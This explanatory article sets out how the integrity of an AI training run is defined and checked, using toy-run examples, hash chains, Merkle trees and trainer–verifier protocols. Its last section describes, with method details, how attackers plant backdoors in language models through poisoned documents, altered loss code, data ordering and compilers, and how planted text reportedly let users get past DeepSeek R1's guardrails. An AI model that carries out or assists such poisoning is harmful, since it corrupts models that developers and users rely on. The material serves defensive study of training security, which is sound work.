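# How the integrity of an AI training run is defined and checked

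## What happens in a training run?

An AI training run has integrity when the declared data, code and settings alone produced the final model, and a record that nobody can alter undetected shows this. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) takes the term from the security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and explains why integrity is harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions that other people can read, but a model learns its behaviour from patterns in a huge amount of data, so an attacker who adds bad examples to that data leaves no altered line of code to find. Understanding how people check a run requires some knowledge of how training works and of a few cryptographic tools that make changes to a record detectable.

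### Weights, loss and updates

A language model is a fixed pattern of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program feeds the model some examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did on them. The examples are stretches of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which describes, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight slightly against its gradient, which lowers the loss on those examples. This change to the weights is called an update, and a setting called the learning rate controls its size.

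A run small enough to do by hand has the same parts. Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0, and let each piece of data be a number d. The loss is ½(w − d)², so the gradient is w − d, and with a learning rate of 0.5 every update is

w ← w − 0.5(w − d)

In words, the weight moves halfway toward the current number. With the data 4, 2, 6 the run goes like this:

| Update | Data d | Weight before | Gradient w − d | Weight after |
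|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

With the same three numbers in the order 6, 4, 2, the weight goes to 3, then 3.5, then 2.75. Later numbers count for more here because the last contributes half its value to the result, the one before it a quarter, and the first an eighth. So a declaration that lists the data without its order does not determine which model the run produces. In the table, the second update changes nothing because the weight is already at 2, so a trainer who skipped it would still finish at 4.

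*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check any step. The model is small by current standards, with 1.61 billion weights. Training took 80,957 updates on 400 billion tokens and about 28 days of computing. The loss on a fixed set of text kept out of training fell from 6.59 to 2.58, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from roughly 1 in 730 to 1 in 13.

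Real runs average the gradient over a batch of many examples before each update. Open-1B's batches held 3.1 million tokens at the start, 4.7 million for most of the run and 9.4 million for the last tenth. One chip can't process that much at once, so engineers split each batch across many chips. Suppose the toy weight is at 0 and the batch contains the examples 4 and 6. One chip computes the gradient −4, another computes −6, the system averages them to −5, and both chips set their copy of the weight to 2.5. Gensyn split Open-1B's batches across 48 graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU processed 16,384 tokens at a time and, in the main part of the run, did so six times before each update, for a total of 4.7 million tokens per batch. Adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, because the chips round after each addition.

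The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, usually also keeps running averages from earlier steps. AdamW, the optimizer used to train Open-1B, stores two extra numbers for every weight: an average of its recent gradients and an average of their squares. Resuming a run correctly requires these numbers as well as the weights, as a variant of the toy run shows. The variant adds a number m, which starts at 0, and each step does m ← 0.5m + (w − d) and then w ← w − 0.5m. The data 4, 2, 6 now takes the weight to 2, 3 and 5. If someone saves only the weight after the second update and restarts with m at 0, the third update gives 4.5 instead of 5.

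A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run at one step, but the weights alone are often not enough to continue from. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning, also saves the optimizer's averages, the step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the place in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. Engineering problems split its run into seven segments, and each restart began from a saved checkpoint.

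Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. A generator computes these numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence. Open-1B's software used the seed 42 to determine, among other things, which collection of text would supply the next document and the order of the documents in each collection.

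What counts as input depends on the stage of training:

- Pretraining builds the model from a very large body of text. For Open-1B two thirds of it was general web pages, and the rest was educational pages, code, science and mathematics.
- Fine-tuning continues from existing weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the starting weights are an input as well. In a cheap and common form called LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small number of added ones.
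- In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, something scores them (human raters, another model or an automatic test), and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The inputs are the tasks and the scoring procedure, plus answers that do not exist until the run is under way.

Banerjee and Aarne infer from this that the stages differ in who can tamper with their data. Pretraining data comes largely from public sources, where an outsider can plant text that may survive the filters. The data for the later stages is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, although user feedback such as a "thumbs up" gives outsiders one way to do it.

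### Fixing a record so that changes show

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a widely used standard, the hash of the single character 4 begins 4b227777, that of 2 begins d4735e3a, and that of 6 begins e7f6c011. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who recorded the 32-byte hash of a checkpoint can check years later whether a file of several hundred gigabytes is still that checkpoint.

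A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key, who computes the signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a trainer signs the hash of the toy run's final weight, 4, and somebody then swaps in a file that contains 5, the signature no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints to guard against this kind of swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. However, a valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed the file. The key may have been stolen, and a signed statement can still be false.

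A commitment lets a person fix a value now and reveal it later. Publishing a hash of the value almost achieves this, but it hides small values badly, because anyone can hash 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until they get the published hash, 4b227777. To prevent this, the person attaches a long random string, called a salt, to the value before hashing, and later reveals both together. ReplayAudit uses a fresh 256-bit salt for the record of every training step. Once the commitment is published, the trainer cannot reveal a 5 where the record had a 4, because that would require a second input with the same hash.

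Training records come in sequence, and a hash chain protects the sequence by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. Writing H for the hash function, the toy run gives:

- h₀ = H(w = 0)
- h₁ = H(h₀, d = 4, w = 2)
- h₂ = H(h₁, d = 2, w = 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, d = 6, w = 4)

If someone later changes the first piece of data from 4 to 5, h₁ changes, and so do h₂ and h₃. A verifier who kept only h₃ can therefore detect a change anywhere in the record, including a change of order. This works only if the trainer cannot replace h₃, since a trainer with the only copy could recompute the whole chain from the new number. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, prevents this by posting commitments on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. In ReplayAudit, the auditor acknowledges the finished record before anyone knows which steps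 will be checked.

A chain also preserves a false entry just as it does a true one. If the trainer had written w = 5 in the last line, h₃ would have covered that value instead. A valid hash does not certify that the computation took place, as Xia and colleagues point out, so someone still has to redo the arithmetic.

Checking one early entry against h₃ means working through every entry after it, which is slow for a long run. A Merkle tree avoids this. In the toy run, the trainer hashes each of the four records (the start and the three updates) to get A, B, C and D, then hashes these in pairs to get AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D), and finally computes root = H(AB, CD). The root fixes all four records and their positions. To show that the third record, with d = 2 and w = 2, belongs to the tree, the trainer sends the verifier that record with D and AB. The verifier hashes the record to get C,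 combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the published root. The verifier needs only two helper hashes and never sees the other records. Cryptographers call this an opening. Each doubling of the number of records adds one helper hash, so a tree over all 80,957 updates of Open-1B would need only 17 per opening. OVIG keeps the checkpoints, optimizer memory and training data off the ledger and puts only their roots on it.

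### Trainer and verifier

The trainer runs the training, and the verifier checks it without trusting the trainer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses these names and makes three things public: a hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program (loss, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision, rules for random seeds), and a commitment to the data. For the toy run, these would be a hash of w = 0, the halfway rule, and a commitment to the numbers 4, 2, 6 in that order.

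Most of this technical work is aimed at outsourced fine-tuning. Hospitals and banks rarely train a model from scratch. According to Su and colleagues, such organizations adapt an open model to their own data and hire a provider because the hardware is expensive. The provider can save money by doing less than the client paid for, such as by dropping parts of batches, reusing old gradients or computing at lower precision. A malicious provider can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The client receives a file of weights and perhaps a plausible loss curve, but neither establishes that the provider followed the agreed procedure. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client wants to know that the delivered checkpoint came from the agreed number of updates, on the agreed data and with the agreed settings, starting from weights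 whose hash the client already trusts.

Anyone can act as the verifier of a published research claim. In January 2026 the chief executive of another AI company accused the Korean developer Upstage of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese one. He cited a 96.8% similarity in certain sections of the weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Upstage was taking part in a government project that required models built from scratch. The next day its chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, with some 2,000 people watching online, as Digital Today reported. The accuser apologized. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* cites experts who thought the affair showed that there was no verification protocol the public and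 the market would accept. Logs released after an accusation are more convincing if their owner committed to them beforehand.

A company that trains its own model cannot be sure of everyone who works on the run. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its large language models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that they had tampered with code in June and July because they were dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

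An intern is probably easier to guard against than other insiders. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, but they also count the junior engineers who handle data and weights every day as a threat. The verifier may be a colleague from the security team who checks records on machines that the suspect administers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a state's intelligence service.

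## What does it mean for a training run to have integrity?

A client checking a provider's training run, or a security team checking a colleague's, first has to decide what would count as tampering. They can't define it by the finished weights alone, because different runs can produce the same weights. The toy run took the weight from 0 to 4 by training on the numbers 4, 2 and 6, but a single update on the number 8 does the same. Integrity depends on how the model was trained, so a definition has to cover the whole history from the starting weights to the released file.

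### States and updates

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, describes training as a chain. The trainer repeatedly applies one function, which takes the current network and a batch of data and returns the next network. Anyone who knows the starting network, the function and the sequence of batches can compute the final network.

Most optimizers need a slightly wider version of this, because the next update depends on more than the weights. Write S(i) for the training state after update i, b(i) for the batch used in that update, and N for the number of updates. Then

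S(i) = f(S(i−1), b(i)) for i = 1, …, N

where f is the declared training code running in its declared environment, and S(0) is the starting state. The state has to contain everything that f reads apart from the batch. If something that affects the result is missing from S, the same state and the same batch can lead to two different results, and a verifier has no single right answer to compare with.

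Saved weights alone are not enough for this, even in the toy run. The weight is 2 after both the first and second updates, so someone with a file containing only the number 2 can't tell whether the next piece of data should be 2 or 6. The state has to include both the weight and the place in the data. In the variant with a running average m, it also includes m. Xia and colleagues point out that leaving out such parts can change how a run proceeds while its visible weights still look plausible.

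The equation must also include random numbers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying pretraining runs, includes seeds in the state if the program computes them and in the batch if somebody supplies them. Because this accounts for every random choice, f always gives the same result for the same inputs.

### What the trainer has to fix

The specification is the declared version of S(0), the batches and f. In practice, a verifier has to check the input data, code, parameter updates, environment and final output, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

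The trainer has to fix which items are in the training set, which of them go into each batch, and in what order. Berghoff's scheme numbers every item, stores a hash of each one, and lists the numbers used at every update. Replacing, adding, dropping or reordering items all count as changes. A replaced item no longer matches its stored hash, and a different order doesn't match the list. When Xia and colleagues removed the batch from the record of each step in a small test version of their system, the checker accepted batches from outside the declared dataset.

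In reinforcement learning, the trainer can fix the tasks, the scoring procedure and the random seeds in advance, but has to record the model's answers and their scores as they arise. A verifier can recompute automatic scores but not human ratings, so those have to be recorded as inputs, ideally with the rater's signature.

The code determines f. Berghoff's list includes the architecture, the loss function, the optimization method, any penalty terms added to the loss, and settings such as the learning rate. But information that belongs in the data can also be hidden in the code. Suppose the declared rule for the toy run were "move halfway toward the current number, and on the third update also add 1". The data would still be 4, 2, 6, and the run would end at 5.

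Liu and Sharma address the large-scale version of this problem by limiting the size of f. They compile one training step into a closed program that reads only the state and the batch, then hash the program and measure its length. Without a limit, a trainer could put an entire pretraining set inside the program and declare no data. A rule as short as "add 1" would still fit within the limit, so somebody has to read the code.

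Nobody can specify the parameter updates in advance, because training consists of computing them. The record therefore has to show the state before and after each update, so that a verifier can redo the calculation. An update counts as wrong if the recorded result differs from the result of f, whether the cause was sabotage, a provider saving money or a faulty chip. It doesn't matter whether the trainer did the calculation. For example, the toy run's second update leaves the weight unchanged, so a trainer who skips the arithmetic still records the right state. Xia and colleagues accordingly say that a successful audit does not establish how much computing the provider did.

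The environment is everything around the code that can affect the arithmetic, such as the type and number of chips, the numerical precision and the software libraries. Berghoff's list includes random seeds but not chips or libraries, so the listed information often doesn't fully determine the result, although the scheme assumes it does. When Xia and colleagues ran the same low-precision matrix multiplications on a GPU and on an ordinary processor, between 0.042% and 0.195% of the entries differed. Installing a new version of a library can therefore change f even if the training code stays the same. A verifier might notice such a change because repeating the run on the declared setup gives different digits, or because the hardware issues a signed statement of what it ran.

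The final output is the released file, which has to contain the weights of S(N). The trainer records a hash of those weights, and a substituted or edited file won't match it. Legitimate processing also changes the hash. For example, developers often round a model's weights to lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The specification then has to list the rounding as a last step, with its own input and output.

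### Five conditions

A trainer can fix all of this and still cheat, so the definition also needs conditions on the run itself. Write In(i) and Out(i) for the states recorded before and after update i. A run has integrity if:

1. The trainer fixes the specification before the run starts.
2. Every update follows it: Out(i) = f(In(i), b(i)).
3. Each update starts where the last one ended: In(1) = S(0), and In(i) = Out(i−1) after that.
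4. The released weights are the weights in Out(N).
5. The record covers every update, and nobody can alter it without the alteration showing.

Each condition rules out something the others would allow. Fixing the specification beforehand stops the trainer from choosing it by its results. The toy run can use the numbers 2, 4 and 6 in six different orders, which give final weights from 2.75 to 4.25. A trainer who wanted a high weight could try all six, computing every update correctly, then keep the run that ended at 4.25 and declare that its order, 2, 4, 6, had been the plan from the start.

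Developers normally experiment before the final training run, and Berghoff allows that this run may be only a small fraction of all the computing. The condition permits such experiments as long as the trainer specifies the final run before starting it. A register of attempts would help here by showing how many runs a trainer had started. Liu and Sharma's system keeps such a register. Each run has its own random number, the verifier registers only one attempt per number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. They use it to stop a cheat from repeating a run until the random checks happen to miss the cheating.

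The most obvious condition is that each update must follow the rule. A trainer breaks this condition by writing 5 after the third update when the rule gives 4.

Continuity between updates is easier to overlook. Suppose the weight is 2 after the second update, and somebody changes the stored value to 3 before the third begins. The third update computes 3 − 0.5(3 − 6) = 4.5, so the record looks like this:

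| Update | Weight before | Data | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct and the data is as declared, but the run ends at 4.5 instead of 4 because the weight was edited between the second and third rows. Correct updates don't limit what such an edit can achieve. For example, a saboteur can make the run end at 10 by setting the weight to 14 before the last update.

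A verifier that checks each update in isolation can miss an edit of this kind. Xia and colleagues built a 20-step test run with a checkpoint every five steps and forged the update at step 7. An earlier version of their verifier accepted forged evidence for later steps because it did not require recomputing the steps that led up to them. The current version recomputes from the checkpoint at step 5 and rejects the same evidence. Xia and colleagues conclude that the set of invalid steps depends on how the verifier checks. Step 8, for example, fails only if the verifier also checks where its starting state came from.

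Liu and Sharma define cheating with a count, which in the notation used here is

I = the number of updates i for which S(i) ≠ f(S(i−1), b(i))

and a run without cheating has I = 0. This formula seems to need no separate condition on continuity, because it has only one value for each state. With the edit above, it would have to treat either the jump from 2 to 3 or the jump from 2 to 4.5 as the result of an update, and neither follows from the rule. But their actual record holds a fingerprint of the state before each update and another after it, so their verifier has to compare the neighbouring fingerprints as well.

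The security proof also treats the output condition as a separate case, because a trainer could carry out every update correctly and then hand over a different model. The proven requirement is slightly looser than the one above, since the released model only has to match some checkpoint that the trainer recorded as a release. If the trainer had recorded the toy weight after the second update as a release, a client could receive 2 instead of 4 and the file would pass. The record shows which step each checkpoint belongs to, so a client who paid for three updates should check that the model comes from the third.

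Finally, the record has to be complete, because a gap leaves the verifier with nothing to compare. Berghoff describes an attack on records that contain only occasional checkpoints. The trainer reports an ordinary number of updates between two checkpoints but actually performed many more, using a large amount of poisoned data. The verifier can confirm the number only by recomputing the training between those checkpoints. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, a provider fails the audit if it does not produce a requested entry, but the result is "inconclusive" if the verifier's own software crashes.

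The last condition requires a tamper-evident record, meaning that people with access may be able to alter it but can't hide having done so. This is a weaker requirement than a tamper-proof record, which nobody can alter. Banerjee and Aarne call for "tamper-proof logging", which hashes and signatures alone do not provide, because an insider with the right permissions can still overwrite or delete the log. A hash kept elsewhere will reveal the change but won't restore the original, so an organization also needs copies that the insider can't reach.

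Protecting an entry against later changes does not make it true. In a 100-step run, Xia and colleagues planted a false loss of about 1.567 at step 19, where recomputation gives 1.317. All the hashes matched, and only recomputation revealed the false value.

### Biba and Clark–Wilson

Computer security had formal models of integrity long before large language models. Kenneth Biba set out one of them in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military models at the time dealt mainly with secrecy, for example by barring users with low clearance from reading highly classified files. Biba reversed this approach to protect integrity, giving every user, program and file an integrity level. Under the strict version of the policy, a program may not write to anything above its level or read anything below it, which keeps unreliable information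 out of reliable files.

Applied to AI, the strict policy would forbid most pretraining, because a developer who wants a trustworthy model could not train it on the public web. Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read less reliable data but then drops to the level of that data. A model trained on even one anonymous forum post would then rank no higher than the post. That is not absurd, given how poisoning works, but it would put nearly every language model on the bottom level, whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

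In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model based on commercial practice, and it fits training much better. A bank protects its accounts mainly by controlling how they change, rather than by ranking its files. It allows changes only through approved procedures, such as a transfer that debits one account and credits another, and it keeps a log from which an auditor can reconstruct each change. In the Clark–Wilson model, an approved procedure must take the data from one valid state to another. A procedure that accepts unchecked input from outside must turn it into valid data or reject it. The model also separates duties, so the person who certifies a procedure isn't allowed to run it.

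Most of this carries over directly to a training run. The training state corresponds to the accounts, f corresponds to the approved procedure, and the training record corresponds to the log. The filters that developers apply to web text check outside input. Separation of duties is a sensible rule for the insider problem. The engineer who approves the training code should not also be able to launch the run alone.

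The analogy fails in one important way. An auditor can check whether a set of accounts balances without knowing every transaction behind it, but weights can't be checked like this. According to Berghoff, the state of a trained network generally does not allow reliable conclusions about what happened during training. The verifier of a training run therefore needs the record to find out whether there is a discrepancy, whereas the bank's auditor can use the log to explain one that the accounts already show.

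### Where the definitions disagree

Recent definitions of integrity in AI differ in much the same way as the two older models. Under some, integrity means that nothing bad got in, and under others it means following the agreed procedure.

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Their definition covers the weights, the training data and the infrastructure, both during development and after release. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, a system for training on rented hardware, want users to be sure that a model comes from the specified dataset and the specified parameters, without modification. Su and colleagues start from a published task T, which fixes the starting model, the data, the training policy and the details needed for repetition. They then define the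 set of honest runs as every run that follows T on supported hardware. Four cases bring out the differences:

| Case | Banerjee and Aarne | Berghoff | Su and colleagues | Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared data contains text that an outsider planted | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| The team openly changes the learning rate halfway, against the declared schedule | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
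| The same procedure on different chips gives different last digits | No breach | Repetition fails | No breach | Breach, if one reads the formula literally |
| Someone alters the optimizer's memory during the run | Breach | Breach | Breach, but their check does not cover it | Breach |

Something like the case of planted text has already happened. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its model R1. They count this as an attack on integrity. But if DeepSeek had published a specification that included those repositories and had followed it exactly, the run would have met all five conditions. The disagreement arises partly because Banerjee and Aarne are describing the integrity of the model, which can be compromised by something that happened before the run began.

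The learning rate change is the opposite case. Engineers sometimes have to intervene when a long run becomes unstable, and an open, approved intervention is neither secret nor unauthorized. But it still breaks the original specification, so a verifier who repeats the run by the declared rule will get different weights. A sensible solution is for the trainer to sign an amended specification, state the weight update at which it takes effect, and publish it before that update. The first condition then holds for each part of the run, and the verifier can see who changed what and when.

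Repeating a run on different chips can give different results, so a definition of integrity has to say how closely a repetition must match. Exact conformity requires the same bits. Under approximate conformity, the verifier accepts any result close enough to the expected one, so Su and colleagues describe a set of honest runs instead of a single correct one. They measure how much honest repetitions differ across hardware and use that as the limit.

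A tolerance for error lets a trainer shift the final result. In the toy run, if the verifier accepts an error of 0.1 in each update, a trainer can add 0.1 every time and finish at 4.175 instead of 4. The total error stays small only because each later update halves the earlier errors, which isn't guaranteed in a real network. Xia and colleagues therefore require exact agreement, citing earlier work in which small permitted deviations add up to a hidden shift in the model. But their method only works if the trainer and verifier use matching chips and software. A tolerance that is too tight can also reject honest work, as happened in up to 0.5% of cases in Su and colleagues' tests with fixed training configurations.

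A run in which someone tampers with the optimizer state does not follow T, so it lies outside Su and colleagues' set of honest runs. But their check is designed to detect deviations large enough to show up in the gradients, and they leave attacks on the optimizer state out of scope. Passing the check therefore does not establish that a run belongs to the set.

Expressing integrity as a probability can also cause confusion. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues set an integrity goal of, for example, 0.999, which means that an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of changing the result unnoticed. This number measures the verifier's chance of catching an attacker. A run with one corrupted update in 100,000 still fails the definition of integrity, however unlikely anyone is to find out. Berghoff points out that checking gives certainty only if the whole run is repeated.

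Integrity also differs from traceability, the ability to find out what went into a model and who did what. Suppose the log of the toy run showed that an operator set the weight to 3 before the last update. Anyone could trace the result of 4.5 to that change, but the run would still have departed from its specification. Conversely, Liu and Sharma let a trainer keep the training program private and publish only a hash of it, so an outsider can have good evidence that a run followed its declared rule without knowing the rule. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues want both integrity and traceability, since they also expect users to learn who built the model, from which data and with which algorithms.

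### Faithful runs and benign runs

The main objection to defining integrity by conformity is that a run can follow a harmful specification perfectly. If a fourth number, 100, is added to the declared data of the toy run, the weight ends at 52, and the five conditions don't rule this out even if 100 is poison. Similarly, an executive who wants a model with a hidden loyalty could put the necessary examples into a confidential dataset before the trainer commits to it, and every update would still be correct. Banerjee and Aarne's definition does cover the executive's case, because the modification is secret even if the most senior person in the company approved it.

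The people who design these checks acknowledge that the checks don't establish whether the training data is trustworthy. Berghoff writes that the method shows only that the trainer used the data provided, and that someone still has to examine the data for manipulation. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the data comes from honest users and contains no malicious samples. That assumption is reasonable in their setting, where a client might send its own traffic-sign images to a cloud company and worry about what the company does with them, but it would be a poor one for a developer who trains on text from the open web.

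Xia and colleagues exclude poisoned data in the declared dataset from their threat model, but use it as a control in a simulation. Their simulated auditor checks 10 of 200 training steps. When the trainer uses undeclared data in 1, 5 or 10 steps, the auditor catches it in about 5%, 22% and 41% of trials, respectively. When the poison is in the declared dataset, the auditor never catches it, however many steps it affects. This result follows from the setup, which counts no step of such a run as a violation, so it shows a limit of the method rather than how poison behaves in real models.

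Integrity makes it useful to inspect the data and code a trainer has declared. If the run may have used other data, a clean dataset isn't reliable evidence about the model. Once a verifier has established that the declared data and code were the only inputs, any harmful influence must come from them or from the starting weights. Liu and Sharma's record also lets a verifier check later whether a particular text was in the training data or absent from it. If a website turns out to have carried poisoned text, a developer with such a record can find out which models were trained on it.

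The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can carry out the inspection. Open-1B's 400 billion tokens amount to roughly 300 billion words, which would take a person more than 2,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Automatic filters therefore have to do most of the inspection, and Berghoff judged in 2020 that the available methods for detecting poisoned data worked well under some circumstances but were not reliable against more sophisticated attacks. Confidentiality is another obstacle. If a company proves that its run was faithful to a secret dataset, outsiders still can't inspect the data and have to rely on whoever was allowed to see it.

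Conformity can also cover the steps before the training run. Berghoff suggests applying the same method to the collection, selection and preparation of the data, so that a verifier could trace an item from its source into the training set. This would make it harder to insert malicious data along the way, but it wouldn't help against text that was already malicious when its author posted it online.

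The starting weights need the same attention, particularly in fine-tuning, where S(0) is a model somebody else trained. If the toy run starts from 8 instead of 0, it ends at 5 instead of 4, even though every update is correct. Liu and Sharma make no claim about where the starting weights came from. They assume the trainer can't hide unlimited information in them, because the verifier can examine them too. That safeguard is weak if the verifier can learn as little about a model's past from its weights as Berghoff says. A client who wants to rule out a backdoor in the original model needs a record of the run that produced it, or some other reason to trust its maker.

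## How can a training run be altered or corrupted?

An outsider can plant text in public training data, but changing the code, the order of the data or the machines requires a way into the developer's systems or into software the developer relies on. Faulty chips can also change a run without any attacker.

### Planted and substituted data

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that could mean 260 million tokens, so larger models seemed somewhat harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document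 began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, and would fill less than a tenth of a typical Open-1B batch.

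The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether the backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

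Planted text may already have reached a major model, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to Banerjee and Aarne, text that Pliny the Liberator placed in public code repositories created a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 that let users get past its safety guardrails. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm it, an outsider would need DeepSeek's training data or a reliable record of which repositories went into it. They would also have to rule out that the model found the text through a web search while answering, which would look much the same to a user.

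A trainer can more easily report a clean batch to an auditor and train on a different one. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) considers this case and measures the effect of a single poisoned update on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. After an update with a tenth of the batch poisoned, Llama 3.2 1B refused about 56% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger, compared with 0.2% after a clean batch. The other models refused between 16% and 43%. Results varied widely between repetitions, and poisoning the same share of the batch was much less effective at making the models comply with harmful requests.

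### Backdoors in the loss code

An attacker who can change the training code can corrupt a model without changing the dataset. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) demonstrates an attack that changes only the code that computes the loss. During training, this code makes altered copies of the current examples, labels them with the answers the attacker wants, and combines the loss on these copies with the ordinary loss. Minimizing the combined loss trains the model on both the ordinary task and the attacker's.

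An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training code without ever seeing the data, the run or the finished model. They could therefore put malicious code in an open-source library and wait for other people to train with it. In one demonstration, changing a single pixel triggered the backdoor in an image classifier. In another, a model trained to count the faces in a photo also secretly learned to identify particular people.

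Inspecting the dataset would not reveal this attack, because the poisoned examples exist only while the program is running. Reading the code can reveal it, but automatic tests probably would not have in 2020, when the tests for three of the most popular training libraries checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value.

### The order of the data

An attacker can also do damage using only genuine examples, because the result of training depends on their order. If the toy run starts at 0 with learning rate η, an update on the number a followed by an update on b gives

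w = η(a + b) − η²a

Only the second term depends on which number comes first, because the second update starts from the weight that the first update changed. With η = 0.5, training on 4 and then 2 gives a weight of 2, while training on 2 and then 4 gives 2.5.

Neural network training has a similar order-dependent term. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit it without access to the model. The attacker trains a smaller model on the same data, ranks the examples from easy to hard by that model's loss, and then supplies them to the real run in an unhelpful order, such as easiest first.

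Changing only the order of whole batches reduced accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, but barely affected a classifier of news articles. Regrouping the examples into new batches did much more damage. The image classifiers did little better than random guessing once the attack began, and the news classifier's accuracy fell by up to 34 percentage points.

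Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images, by choosing ones whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. In this attack, the attacker does more than reorder the data, also repeating some examples and leaving out others.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. The models in these experiments were small and were trained on the same data 50 to 200 times, and the attacker used the first pass to rank that data. In pretraining, a large language model is often trained on most of its text only about once.

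Shumailov and colleagues point out that the attack code could be outside the training program, in the operating system, the disk or the software that manages storage. A verifier who compares only the hash of the training code would then miss it.

### Compilers and faulty chips

A compiler translates a model into fast instructions for a particular chip. To save time, it merges or reorders operations, which slightly changes how results are rounded. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found differences of less than a millionth between the outputs of ordinary models and their compiled versions. They then built models that magnify these differences, so that a trigger in the input had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards. The compilers were official, unmodified versions. The result held for six models, three compilers and two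 kinds of hardware.

Some models have this kind of weakness by accident. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found inputs for 31 of them where compilation alone changed the model's answer.

A malicious compiler can even insert a backdoor into a clean model. The attack described in *ImpNet* (2022) worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. In both studies, the change happens when somebody prepares a finished model for use. But developers also compile their training programs, and according to *ImpNet*, an attacker could exploit that step too.

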